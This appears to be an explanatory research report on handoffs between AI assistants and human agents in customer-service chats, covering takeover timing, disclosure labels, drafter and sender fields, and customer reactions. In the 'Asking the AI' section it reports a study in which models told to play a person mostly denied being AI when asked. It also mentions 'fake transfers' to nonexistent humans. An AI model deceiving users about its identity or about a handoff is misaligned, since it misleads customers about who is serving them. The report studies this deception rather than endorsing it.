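| Braked for an obvious red stop sign | 0.87 s | standard deviation 0.24 s |
| Pressed the takeover button | 3.12 s | 1.95 to 5.55 s |
| Regained control after pressing it | 3.89 s | 0.05 to 21.20 s |
| Took over during a 60-second countdown | 19.8 s | standard deviation 9.3 s |

The reactions in the second row are fairly uniform. The third row is more worrying, because a system that treated the button press as the end of the handoff would have counted some drivers as in control about 20 seconds too soon.

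Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. People were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at another task. Age had no consistent effect. An earlier review they discuss found that drivers who had more time took longer to take over but did it better, so a short average takeover time can mean that the experimenters gave drivers little time.

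Results from real vehicles also vary. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle, and found that the request to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane, which few drivers in any of these studies could have responded to in time.

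### What the car does if nobody answers

*UN Regulation No. 157*, in the version that took effect in January 2023, covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. When such a system can't continue, it must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over.

1. If the car knows about the problem in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For something unexpected, such as roadworks, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
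2. The car displays a picture of hands and a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both. It suspends any film or other entertainment on its own screens, and it keeps driving.
3. After four seconds at the latest, it must intensify the warning and include a vibration.
4. If the driver takes hold of the wheel and the sensors confirm that he or she is paying attention, the system switches off.
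5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop in the safest place it can reach. The driver can still take over while this is happening.

A severe fault can trigger the stop immediately. Otherwise, the car should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except for very brief jolts to get the driver's attention. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 to stop at that rate. If it doesn't slow down while waiting for the driver, it must signal the driver to take over at least 520 metres before a planned exit.

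The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed more than ten seconds to take over, although the drivers had no reason to hurry and no escalating alarm. The rule is still sensible because the car stops if the driver doesn't take over in time.

Two other provisions bear directly on the Interflug incident. A firm press on the brake or accelerator switches the system off if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise the press is ambiguous, and the car issues a transition demand to get a clear action from the driver. When the system switches off, the car must not switch to another function that continuously steers or controls the speed, because the driver might not realise that it was still partly automated.

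UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before late January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they gain approval under the new rules.

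### What carries over to the refund chat

The rule that only one party has control is easier to enforce in chat than in the air. A pilot and an autopilot can move different parts of the tail at the same time, but sending a message is a single action that software can restrict to one party. The AI can keep drafting while Maria has control, as long as it can't send anything.

In step 3 of the refund example, the AI announces a transfer before Maria has agreed to it. Under the pilots' procedure, which requires explicit acceptance, the AI would tell the customer that it is asking for a colleague, keep responsibility for the conversation, and announce Maria only once she has accepted. This would also prevent the "fake transfer" that *MemComposer* describes, because the AI wouldn't announce a transfer that nobody had accepted. But Maria's click on "accept", like the driver's button press, doesn't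 show that she has understood the case. The nearest test of whether the person taking over understands the case is the I-PASS programme in hospitals, and applying its results to chat is still an inference.

Both Maria and the customer need to see who has control. At Nagoya, the stabiliser indicators were outside the pilots' forward view and hard to read in a dark cockpit. Regulation 157 requires a signal near the driver's line of sight that changes when a transition demand begins. This suggests putting Maria's marker next to the box where she types, rather than in the corner of a busy screen. For customers, there is direct evidence from Gnewuch and colleagues, who tested disclosure to real customers in a live chat, but they did not test what the operator sees.

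The AI also needs a fallback, since Maria may not answer. In the refund case, it could stop making offers, save the conversation, tell the customer that nobody is free, and arrange a call at a fixed time. The customer may get annoyed while waiting, but nothing else gets worse. Stopping is risky with a suicidal caller, so the fallback has to be another person or an emergency service. The organisation therefore has to work out, for each kind of conversation, a low-risk fallback equivalent to parking an automated car.

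Neither Gnewuch and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied whether the operator had to accept a handoff, or what the AI did if nobody took over. These two lessons have a good record in aircraft and a clear rationale in cars, and they would be easy to test in a contact centre.

### Where the comparison fails

Time matters much less in a chat. A car can travel most of a kilometre in 25 seconds, but a customer may hardly notice a delay of that length. Deploying organisations shouldn't copy the ten-second limit, or train operators to accept as fast as drivers do. It would be better to let Maria read first and have the AI tell the customer she is doing so. Phone calls fall in between, because silence on the line soon becomes uncomfortable.

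The user's position is also different. Passengers don't need to know which pilot is flying, and in an automated car the person who takes over is usually one of the people the car is serving. The refund customer has no controls but is still part of the conversation. Who seems to be replying partly determines what the customer reveals, what they believe and whether they keep asking for a person. The pilots' exchange doesn't include telling the customer that control has changed, so chat needs a fourth step in which someone does.

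Finally, a driver has one car, but Maria may have several conversations open, and giving each conversation one controller doesn't limit how many she has. Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and showing recent signs of alertness, such as blinking or head movements. A contact centre that sends Maria a handoff because her status is "online" checks little more than whether she is at her desk. She could be in the middle of a difficult reply to someone else. If working memory matters as much in chat as it seems to in driving, each extra conversation should make her next takeover worse, but that is a guess based on driving simulators. It would be more useful to count the conversations waiting for her reply and send the refund customer to someone with fewer.

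## How can a system show who is speaking?

A chat customer needs some signal of who is replying, and writing style is a poor one. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), which tested unlabeled AI-altered posts, advises readers not to judge authorship from writing style alone. It leaves platforms to decide whether and how to disclose the AI's involvement.

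### A notice at the start, or at each change

The simplest signal is one line before the first reply, such as "An AI assistant and our staff answer in this chat." The customer learns that either may reply, but not which of them wrote a given message, and the line will probably have scrolled away by the time a staff member joins. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) add that companies can leave such notices out, that people stop noticing them, and that some users don't know to look for one. Their January 2026 screenshots of two popular chatbots, Claude and Character.AI, show the notices in small print.

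A marker at each change of control, such as "Maria has joined the chat", tells the customer who is replying now. Where the law requires disclosure, Meta's *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy*, updated in September 2026, requires an automated chat to identify itself at the start, after a long gap, or when the conversation moves from a person to automation. The policy has no matching rule for a move from automation to a person. In the refund example, an airline that did only what the policy requires would announce the change at step 7 but could let Maria begin step 4 unannounced. A customer who mistook her for the bot might keep asking for a person.

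Markers add only two lines to the refund customer's chat. None appears at steps 5 and 6, because Maria keeps control throughout. But someone who reads just the latest message in a phone notification will miss the markers. And if the software posts "Maria has joined" when it offers her the chat, the marker is false until she accepts.

### Labels on messages and on words

A label on every message adds a few words each time, and it stays with the message when people scroll or take screenshots. People may stop reading the labels after the third or fourth. If the only choices are "AI" and "Maria", the label also can't accurately describe step 5, where both contributed. *Who Asked for This?* (2026), which is about writing documents with AI, similarly objects that a two-way label cannot explain how proofreading, revising and rewriting each shaped a passage in turn.

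The software could instead shade the words that came from the AI. Writing tools can already track which words those are, but the marking tends to disappear when the text is finished. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a tool that showed AI suggestions in grey until the writer deliberately accepted them, for example by pressing Tab. After that, the AI's text looked the same as the writer's, although the logs still distinguished them. A chat tool built this way would show Maria, but not the customer, which words were the AI's.

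If the customer could see the shading, it would cover everything in step 5 except "$240", which would helpfully show that Maria set the sum. But shading can't mark deletions, so if Maria had also removed a sentence wrongly promising payment within a day, the customer wouldn't see that edit. Shading is also hard to read on a small screen, and it doesn't show whether Maria read the rest.

A percentage takes less space. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers learned what share of a text came from AI, and some who thought the share was small felt the author had remained in control. A percentage would be misleading for step 5. If Maria changed one word of a 40-word message, the message would be about 98 percent AI, even though she decided the only thing the customer had asked about.

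*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes a much more detailed label. It rates a text separately on six scales, including how the AI generated it, how far a person reviewed it and how much control people had. The ratings form a code such as F4 G4 E2 I4 C2 T2, which can apply to a single paragraph. Software can expand the code into sentences, but the explanation would be longer than many chat messages. This level of detail could suit an auditor, but a customer waiting for a refund won't look up what the code means.

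The table applies each signal to the refund conversation, together with the remaining option, which is to answer truthfully when the customer asks.

| Signal | Step 3: AI announces transfer | Step 4: Maria writes | Step 5: Maria edits AI draft | Step 6: Maria sends AI draft | Step 7: AI resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
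| Marker at each change | Nothing yet | "Maria has joined" | Nothing new | Nothing new | "The assistant is replying again" |
| Label on every message | "AI" | "Maria" | "AI draft, edited and sent by Maria" | "AI draft, sent by Maria" | "AI" |
| Shaded words | Whole message | None | All but "$240" | Whole message | Whole message |
| Answer when asked | "I'm an AI" | "I'm a person" | "I'm a person. An AI drafted that and I changed the sum" | "I'm a person, but an AI drafted that" | "I'm an AI. Maria has left" |

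Shading shows who worded a message but not who sent it, so steps 6 and 7 look identical with shading alone. Markers identify only the sender. Of the first four signals, only a detailed label on each message shows both, so its wording matters a good deal. The summary the AI writes for Maria in step 3 also needs a label, so that she doesn't mistake it for a colleague's.

### What to write on a blended message

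*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites research showing that a label's wording and presentation affect how people understand it. For a message that the AI drafted and Maria sent, a company might consider the following.

| Wording | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-drafted, reviewed by Maria" | False | True only if she read the rest | False unless the message is very short |
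| "Written by Maria with automated tools" | True if she used any | Misleading, since she wrote only the sum | False |
| "Maria" | True | True of the sender only | True of the sender only |
| "AI-drafted, sent by Maria" | False | True, but omits her change | True |

The word "reviewed" in the first wording is risky. The software can record that Maria clicked and how long the draft was on her screen, but not whether she checked the fare rules. If the airline puts "reviewed by Maria" on every draft she releases, it is vouching for a check it doesn't know she made. The wording also leaves out her edit in step 5, so the customer might think the $240 figure came from the AI.

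"Written by Maria with automated tools" is worse because almost anything counts as an automated tool, from a spelling checker to a system that composed the whole reply. As *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* points out, disclosing grammar correction is not the same as disclosing full generation. The order of the words matters too. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged online comments labeled by source. Many took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had written the comment, used AI to polish it and remained accountable. They more often took "AI with human assistance" to mean that the AI had written it and a person had only supervised or corrected it. These readings come from an exploratory look at participants' explanations, and the comments were not customer-service replies. Still, the findings suggest that a customer who sees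 Maria named first will assume she wrote the reply.

An employee's name alone is harder to call false, because a name above a message can mean either that she wrote it or that she sent it. Zendesk relies on the second meaning when it sends approved drafts under the employee's name, but a customer has no reason to know that. If the software sends a message without her involvement, the name is plainly false.

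The safest wording names only actions that the software can verify: "Drafted by AI, amount changed and sent by Maria" for step 5, and "Drafted by AI, sent by Maria" for step 6. Customers may prefer different wording, and the law may require different wording, but these labels would be true. The second label shows how little Maria did, so a company may dislike it, but customers have a reason to want that information.

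### When the name or the voice stays the same

Some services show the same name and picture whether an AI or a person is replying. Meta offers an AI agent that answers customers first on a business's WhatsApp number, "in your brand's voice", and hands conversations to the business's own software when needed. The customer keeps writing to the same number, so the text has to show any change of speaker, for example with a message that begins "Maria here, I've taken over from the assistant."

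A fixed name can mislead users if it implies that the speaker is always an AI or always a person. "Airline Support" names the organisation behind the reply, so it stays accurate whoever writes. "Lisa, an automated chatbot", the name used in the experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, was false whenever an employee wrote the answer. A human name with a photograph is similarly misleading when the AI writes.

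On a phone call, no label can stay in view. The company can play a notice such as "You are speaking with an automated system", but a caller who misses it while looking for a booking number won't hear it again. Repeating a two-second label before each of 20 replies would add 40 seconds to the call, so spoken labels are practical only at changes of control. A deliberately artificial voice would identify the AI throughout the call without adding any time. This would fail if the same voice also read out text that people had typed, as in Presto's drive-through system, because callers couldn't tell the two apart. Callers could also mistake the AI's wording for Maria's if she read its draft aloud.

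### Asking the AI

A caller who has missed every notice can still ask whether they are talking to an AI. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue for "disclosure by design", under which an AI explicitly says that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. They want developers to build this into the model itself, through training or attached filters, because the company that deploys a model can easily leave out a label. Since users decide when to ask, people who enjoy talking to a fictional character don't have to put up with constant reminders. Users also get the answer during the conversation, whereas detecting synthetic speech in a live call is still an open problem.

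The rule has to define what counts as asking. "Are you a human?" counts, but "What was your childhood like?" doesn't. Nor do "Are you a woman?" and "Are you my girlfriend?", because Gausen and colleagues treat these as roles an AI can play without denying that it is an AI. But a user who steps outside a role-play to check ("you're still an AI, right?") must get a straight answer. The researchers rejected a fixed safe phrase that would always trigger disclosure, partly because inexperienced users wouldn't know it and partly because attackers would know which phrase to train a model to ignore.

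They then tested whether existing models behaved this way. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. Each combination was repeated ten times, giving 7,000 answers per model. Another AI graded the answers and counted evasive ones as failures. On a sample of 200, the grader disagreed with the human raters only twice.

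| Instructions to the model | Answers that disclosed the AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Near 100% for most models, much lower for Hume's EVI |
| Play a named person | Under 50% for most models |
| Play the person and never break character | Lower still |
| Play the person and never say you are AI | Below 1.5% for all six |
| The same, after "Always disclose you are AI when asked" | Below 25% |

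The second row matters most for customer service. A company that gives its assistant a name and a personality may unintentionally make it less honest about being an AI. Gausen and colleagues also tested two of the models with spoken questions, using six synthetic voices. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while the results for Hume's EVI were mixed.

One sentence of instructions removed the behaviour almost completely, which weakens part of the argument for preferring model behaviour to labels, namely that a deploying company can't remove it. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that current models fall short, and they propose training methods that developers already use for other safety rules. Disclosure by design is therefore a reasonable goal for developers, but customers can't rely on it yet. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current products,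 because the tested models are old by late 2026 and each test was a single question in English with no prior conversation. The rule also doesn't help people who never think to ask.

### "Are you human?" just after a handoff

Gausen and colleagues treat "Are you a human?" as a question about identity because "a system cannot truthfully be both AI and human." That is true of a model, but the refund customer is talking to an airline that replies through both an AI and human operators.

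Suppose the customer asks just after step 4. If Maria types "I'm a person", that is true. If the AI drafts the answer, a model that follows the rule will write "I'm an AI assistant", and this will go out under Maria's name if she clicks as quickly as she does in step 6. A model instructed to write as Maria will draft "Yes, I'm a person", which is true if she sends it and false if the software sends it automatically. The model's input may not show which will happen. It would be better for the software to detect the question, as the filters that Gausen and colleagues propose would do, and then check who has control. If Maria does, the software should leave the reply blank so that she has to type it.

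If a customer asks "Am I talking to a bot?", Maria can truthfully answer "I'm a person" and still mislead them. The customer may be wondering about the earlier messages, and her answer suggests that a person sent those too. If the question comes after step 6, she could say, "I'm Maria, a person. An AI answered before I joined, and it drafted my last two messages."

Step 7 exposes a gap in the rule. If the customer asks "Are you still Maria?", the question resembles "Are you my girlfriend?", which the AI may answer in character. But unlike a role-play character, Maria is a real employee who was in the conversation a minute ago, so a yes would be a lie about who is replying. In shared conversations, a question about whether a named employee is present should count as a question about identity.

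The rule also applies only to models, so it wouldn't stop an employee writing as Lisa from answering "yes" when a customer asked if she was a bot.

### Separate fields for drafter and sender

A label or an answer can be reliable only if the software records who drafted each message and who sent it. Email has long had separate fields for this. Resnick (2008), in *Internet Message Format*, defines "From" as the author, the person or system responsible for writing the message, and "Sender" as whoever transmits it. If a secretary sends a message for someone else, the secretary goes under "Sender" and the author under "From". The "Sender" field is required when there are several authors and should be left out when the author and sender are the same.

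| Step | From | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Maria | (same) |
| 5 | AI and Maria | Maria |
| 6 | AI | Maria |
| 7 | AI | (same) |

The email format could already distinguish these four messages, unlike the chat window in the refund example, but it can't show which author chose the sum. A chat system that stored only the drafter and the sender would do slightly worse than email, because steps 5 and 6 would look the same. It would need a third field for edits.

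Email also shows why one field shouldn't identify both who wrote a message and who handled it. Crocker (2021) explains in *Email Author Header Field* that mailing lists began to rewrite the "From" field so that their messages would pass strict new checks by mail systems. The field increasingly identified the handler, so Crocker proposed a new "Author" field to preserve the writer's name. The name above a chat message can also leave readers unsure whether it identifies the writer or the handler.

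Some chat platforms record part of this information. Telegram, a messaging app, has one field for the account a message comes from and another for the bot that "actually sent the message on behalf of the business account". A third field identifies a bot that Telegram describes as having generated the message. This comes close to distinguishing the drafter from the sender, but Telegram cannot detect whether Maria has pasted in a draft from another program. Meta's *Human Agent* describes a tag that businesses use when a person replies up to seven days after a user's message. The tag identifies the reply as a person's but doesn't show who drafted it.

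### One owner at a time

Meta has replaced Messenger's Handover Protocol with *Conversation Routing*, which works in much the same way. One program at a time is the "thread owner", and programs change the owner with a small set of commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pass | The owner gives control to another program |
| Take | A program with the business's permission takes control |
| Request | A program asks for control, and the owner can agree or ignore it |
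| Release | The owner gives up control, and the default program answers next |
| Extend | The owner keeps control for up to seven days instead of 24 hours |

"Request" works only if the business has not chosen a default program. Without a default, every connected program receives each message, and any of them can answer it. Meta warns businesses to coordinate the programs so that customers don't get duplicate replies.

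1. The customer asks, "How much will I get back?" The AI's program and Maria's inbox both receive the question.
2. Maria starts typing.
3. The AI sends "You will receive $420."
4. Maria sends "You will receive $240."

Both messages arrive, and the customer can't tell whether the second corrects the first. If Maria had held exclusive control, step 3 would have failed. According to the older protocol's documentation, the AI's program would have received the error "Message failed to send because another app is controlling this thread now."

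If another program has control and Maria replies from Meta's own inbox or moves a message to its main folder, the inbox takes over automatically. Either action takes control completely, which is close to what the Interflug incident suggested. Meta doesn't list typing as a trigger, however, so Maria should move the message before she starts her reply. Otherwise, an AI reply could go out while she is writing.

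A program can also announce a transfer and pass control in the same request. Meta's example includes the text "Let me transfer you to our live agent." Combining the two makes a "fake transfer" less likely, although the command doesn't wait for anyone to accept. Meta uses the same sentence in its example for releasing control, which doesn't notify any other program. A developer who copied this second example could promise the customer a person but leave the conversation with the default program, which might be the same bot.

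Even the software can't always determine who has control. According to Meta's *Conversation Control APIs*, an Instagram program that is neither the owner nor the default can detect that another program has control and when that control expires, but can't identify that program. 360dialog connects businesses to WhatsApp, and its *known limitations* states that there is no way to look up the current owner of a WhatsApp conversation. Developers have to infer the owner from notifications, but releasing control doesn't generate a handover notification. A program that relies on those notifications could keep showing Maria's name after she has left.

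## How do people react when they learn, or wrongly guess, who is speaking?

If the chat window still shows Maria's name after an AI has replaced her, the customer keeps writing to the AI as if it were Maria. This matters because people write differently to a person than to a machine and judge the same reply differently depending on who they think sent it.

### Telling customers that a person may step in

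The best evidence from real customers comes from an experiment with Lisa, the telecommunications chatbot backed by human employees. Gnewuch and colleagues randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. One group saw no mention of employees. Another read in the welcome message that a human colleague would answer any question the chatbot couldn't. A third group got a similar notice only when an employee stepped in, and the last group got both notices.

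The researchers expected customers to treat a pure chatbot like a search box and type fragments such as "wrong bill", but to write full sentences if they knew a person might read the message. They measured the length and complexity of messages and the share of small grammatical words such as "the" and "but", which people leave out of keyword searches. They also counted the replies employees had to send.

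The researchers then ran an online experiment to look for the reason. They asked 288 people to contact a phone company about an unexpectedly high bill. No employee took part. Where one would have stepped in, the software waited 50 seconds, the average time employees had taken to reply to real customers. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about making a good impression.

| Notice to the customer | Words per message (real customers) | Employee replies per chat (real customers) | Words per message (online) | Concern about impression, 1 to 7 (online) |
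|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.12 | 0.74 | 7.11 | 2.74 |
| At the start | 8.75 | 1.03 | 9.02 | 3.66 |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.21 | 1.02 | 10.61 | 3.51 |
| Both | 8.90 | 1.26 | 12.26 | 3.54 |

The notice at the start made real customers' messages 23 percent longer, and employees sent 39 percent more replies. Gnewuch and colleagues explain that long, natural sentences were harder for the chatbot to recognise, so it passed more of them to employees. Customers may have written more partly because they cared about the impression they made. In the online results, this concern was greater among people who knew about a human colleague, and it statistically accounted for part of the change in their writing.

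Another experiment, with 410 people, tested whether customers were reacting only to the chatbot's admission that it might not know the answer. A neutral wording had the same effect. The company solved customers' problems about equally well in all four groups, so the longer messages did not just reflect more trouble getting help.

The explanation fits the third row of the table less well. Real customers who got only the later notice wrote messages about 1 percent longer, yet employees sent them 38 percent more replies. The average length includes messages from before the notice appeared, and 38.5 percent of the customers due to receive the notice never did, because no employee had to step in. The researchers did find a small effect on writing style in their statistical model. But customers may also have asked more questions, or harder ones, once they knew an employee was there, and message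 length would not show that.

Disclosure had other drawbacks. Chats with either notice lasted about a minute longer. Customers who got the notice at the start sounded slightly more negative and were more likely to ask for an employee, although only 3.3 percent of all chats included such a request. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that the extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38 to 70 percent. They suggest telling customers that the chatbot's colleagues "don't mind if you communicate with them like a robot", but they did not test this.

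The chatbot dates from 2019 and could only match messages to prepared answers. Current language models handle full sentences well, and may even find a detailed question easier than "wrong bill". Gnewuch and colleagues expected the effect on workload to fade as the technology improved. The wish to make a good impression on a human reader depends less on the software, so that effect may have lasted. Nobody appears to have repeated the field experiment with a newer chatbot, so its figure of 38 percent more staff time isn't a reliable basis for a company's budget today.

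### Announcing the handoff

Other researchers have studied whether customers like seeing the AI and the employee work together. *The Future of Work* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,403 participants. According to the University of Auckland's *The burgeoning business of bots* (2023), participants in one experiment played a prospective student looking for a data science course, and another experiment took place in a financial consultancy.

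Making the coordination visible, for example by telling the customer that the chatbot was passing a task to an employee, made the pair seem more like a team and the service seem smoother, which raised satisfaction. Stating a goal that the chatbot and the employee shared had the same effects. Participants also preferred visible collaboration to arrangements in which the AI only assisted the employee or replaced them. In an article about their findings, Le, Sajtos and Kunz attribute this preference to transparency, because customers could follow who was doing what.

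A human supervisor also raised satisfaction. The University of Auckland gives the example of Hana, a chatbot at the phone company One New Zealand, which tells customers that they can always take their request to a person. The researchers recommend that the chatbot announce each handoff and that the employee acknowledge it in front of the customer. In the refund case, Maria would mention in her first message that the assistant had passed her the request.

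This seems to conflict with the more negative tone that Gnewuch and colleagues found. The results may differ because of what customers were told. Lisa's welcome message said only that a colleague might step in if the chatbot failed, whereas Le and colleagues showed people a team with a plan. The studies also measured different outcomes. Participants in a role-play rated their satisfaction, while software estimated real customers' mood from their messages. Neither result shows whether customers come back after a well-announced handoff.

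The timing of the offer to talk to a human can matter too. Gnewuch and colleagues summarise an online experiment by Huang and Dootson (2022), in which customers became more aggressive if they were told they could talk to an employee only after the chatbot had failed, while customers who knew beforehand took the failure better. An airline that mentions Maria only as a last resort may therefore send her angrier customers.

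### Why disclosure can help when the bot fails

In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt found that labelling a company's AI can make customers trust it less, depending on how important the request is and whether the AI succeeds. Their participants read a chat in which "Leon", who worked for an energy company, tried to transfer their electricity contract to a new address. At the end, half of them learned that Leon was a chatbot. In the version where the request was important, the customer would pay a much higher rate if the transfer failed.

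The first experiment had 201 participants and the second 197. They rated their trust in Leon from 1 to 7.

| What happened in the chat | Trust if Leon's identity stayed hidden | Trust after learning Leon was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Leon solved a routine request (first experiment) | 6.33 | 6.26 |
| Leon solved an important request (first experiment) | 6.56 | 6.10 |
| Leon solved the request (second experiment) | 6.28 | 6.27 |
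| Leon failed (second experiment) | 3.55 | 4.06 |

Disclosure clearly reduced trust only for the important request, and after a failure it increased trust. Mozafari and colleagues argue that people look for a cause when something goes wrong, and learning that they were talking to a chatbot gives them one. The separate parts of the trust score support this. After a failure, disclosure left ratings of Leon's competence unchanged at about 3.1, but raised ratings of his integrity from 3.77 to 4.58 and of his goodwill from 3.58 to 4.39. People may suspect that an employee who fails to help isn't trying, but that suspicion is less natural with a chatbot.

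The effect is modest, and a failed chat still scored far below a successful one. The difference between disclosure's effect after failure and its effect after success was also not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Most participants probably already suspected that Leon was a chatbot. In the second experiment, those who were never told rated him 2.68 on average, on a scale from 1 (chatbot) to 7 (human). For many of those who were told, the disclosure would have confirmed what they already thought.

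Participants learned who was speaking only at the end, so the experiments can't show what effect an early label would have. They also didn't include a handoff. Still, they give the airline a reason to label the AI before Maria takes over from it. If the customer thinks one of Maria's colleagues wrote the first, unhelpful replies, Maria may have to answer for that imagined colleague.

Other studies of labelled chatbots differ on the size of the effect. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from chatbots or people. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by nearly 80 percent. *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (2024) found no significant effect of disclosure in an experiment with 194 people. The eight people interviewed for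 that study cared more about a friendly tone and willingness to help than about whether they were talking to a chatbot. The settings may explain some of the difference, because a customer who wants a refund has a reason to stay in the chat whoever replies, while someone who gets an unexpected sales call can just hang up.

### An AI draft under a doctor's name

When a person sends a reply drafted by an AI, both have contributed, and a label has to credit someone. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how patients react to that credit. The study surveyed members of a volunteer patient committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023, and 1,455 responded.

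Each person read up to three imaginary exchanges with a doctor. The patient requested a refill, asked about a side effect, or asked about a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or the AI had written the reply, and it named the doctor, the AI, or no one as its author, making 18 combinations. Some labels were deliberately false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of the name.

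| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|
| AI's text over doctors' text | 0.30 |
| Doctor named over AI named | 0.13 |
| No author named over AI named | 0.09 |
| Doctor named over no author named | No significant difference |

People preferred the AI's text but also preferred replies labelled as a doctor's. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and the ratings gap between AI and doctor text was widest, at 0.43 points, for how cared for people felt. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label mattered more for the possible cancer than for the refill. The effects of text and label also seemed independent. If they add up, a correctly labelled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labelled doctor's reply.

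The last row of the table suggests that patients assume a doctor wrote an unlabelled message. A clinic that leaves off the label therefore gets the benefit of naming a doctor as the author without saying anything false.

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the respondents ranked five ways of disclosing the AI. One third, well short of a consensus, put this wording first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Nearly the same wording would be false for step 6 of the refund chat, where Maria sends the AI's draft unchanged. Patients ranked the statements by how pleasant they found them and were not asked which best described a message that an AI had composed.

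The AI was GPT-3.5, an old model by the time the results appeared, and two doctors on the team checked its replies for accuracy and made minimal changes. Newer models may write better replies, which would increase the preference for AI text. The respondents tended to be older and well educated, and none was waiting for an answer about a real scan. The survey is good evidence of first impressions but little evidence of how a patient would feel after months of such messages from a doctor they know.

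Researchers have found the same pattern with other kinds of text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies in which people preferred AI-written answers and advertisements until they learned the source, and then liked them less. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), disclosure lowered readers' ratings of essays and stories, especially when the AI had generated the content. It also made the ratings vary more from reader to reader. On that evidence, customers would probably mind the AI's part in the refund chat more than they would mind Maria running her own message through a grammar checker.

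The order in which a label credits the person and the AI also affects trust. In *Label Over Logic?*, people rated their trust in online commenters. Comments labelled as human scored 3.69, "human with AI assistance" 3.39, "AI with human assistance" 3.06 and AI alone 2.93. A company that can choose between the two middle labels therefore has an incentive to put the person first, whatever the person actually did. Comments without a label scored 2.83, no better than those labelled as AI. The Duke patients gave unlabelled messages the benefit of the doubt, but they believed the messages came from a clinic, an advantage that anonymous online comments lack.

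### When people mistake a person for an AI

People can also suspect that a truthful human reply comes from an AI. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, analysed 75,777 conversations on the Vandrevala Foundation's WhatsApp crisis helpline in India. Trained counsellors handled all of them, and the foundation prohibits unsanctioned AI use during chats. Clients still suspected AI in 1,157 conversations. The share of conversations with such suspicions rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025.

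Two clients said they would rather have an AI, and 250 said they wanted a human. Clients often suspected they were talking to an AI when the counsellor didn't answer a question directly, or when replies were repetitive, impersonal or slow. Shah and colleagues point out that a busy counsellor with several chats open and a standard set of safety questions can easily produce replies like these. Likewise, if Maria relies on prepared text to save time, customers may take her for the chatbot she has just replaced.

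In 975 of the conversations, the counsellor reassured the client, for example by writing "I assure you; this is not ai!" Afterwards, 55 percent of clients seemed less suspicious and another 28 percent moved on. In the other 182, the counsellor returned to the client's problem without answering. Just under half of those clients moved on, and the rest kept pressing, became frustrated or left.

Reassurance therefore looks much better than avoidance, and a client in crisis who leaves may lose help they need. But counsellors chose how to respond, and they may have avoided the question mostly with clients who were already hostile. A language model classified the conversations and was instructed to count a client who simply dropped the topic as "less suspicious", so the 55 percent may include people who kept their doubts to themselves. Many chats also began with messages marked as automated, and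 some clients may have been asking about those, in which case they were right to suspect a machine.

The reassurance was also true, as far as the foundation knows, though Shah and colleagues concede that a few counsellors may have secretly used AI to draft replies. For those counsellors, writing "this is not AI" would be risky, because a client who later found out would have reason to doubt everything else they had said. Clients also can't treat the sentence as proof that they are talking to a person, since a chatbot could send the same words.

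The 2.6 percent counts only clients who voiced their suspicion. When researchers ask directly, far more people say they suspect AI. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days. Three threads contained only people, and the other six also included unlabeled AI agents with ordinary display names. In a questionnaire at the end, 61 percent of students in the human-only threads thought that someone there was an AI. The figure was 66 percent in threads where the agents had no personality and 64 percent where they played particular kinds of people.

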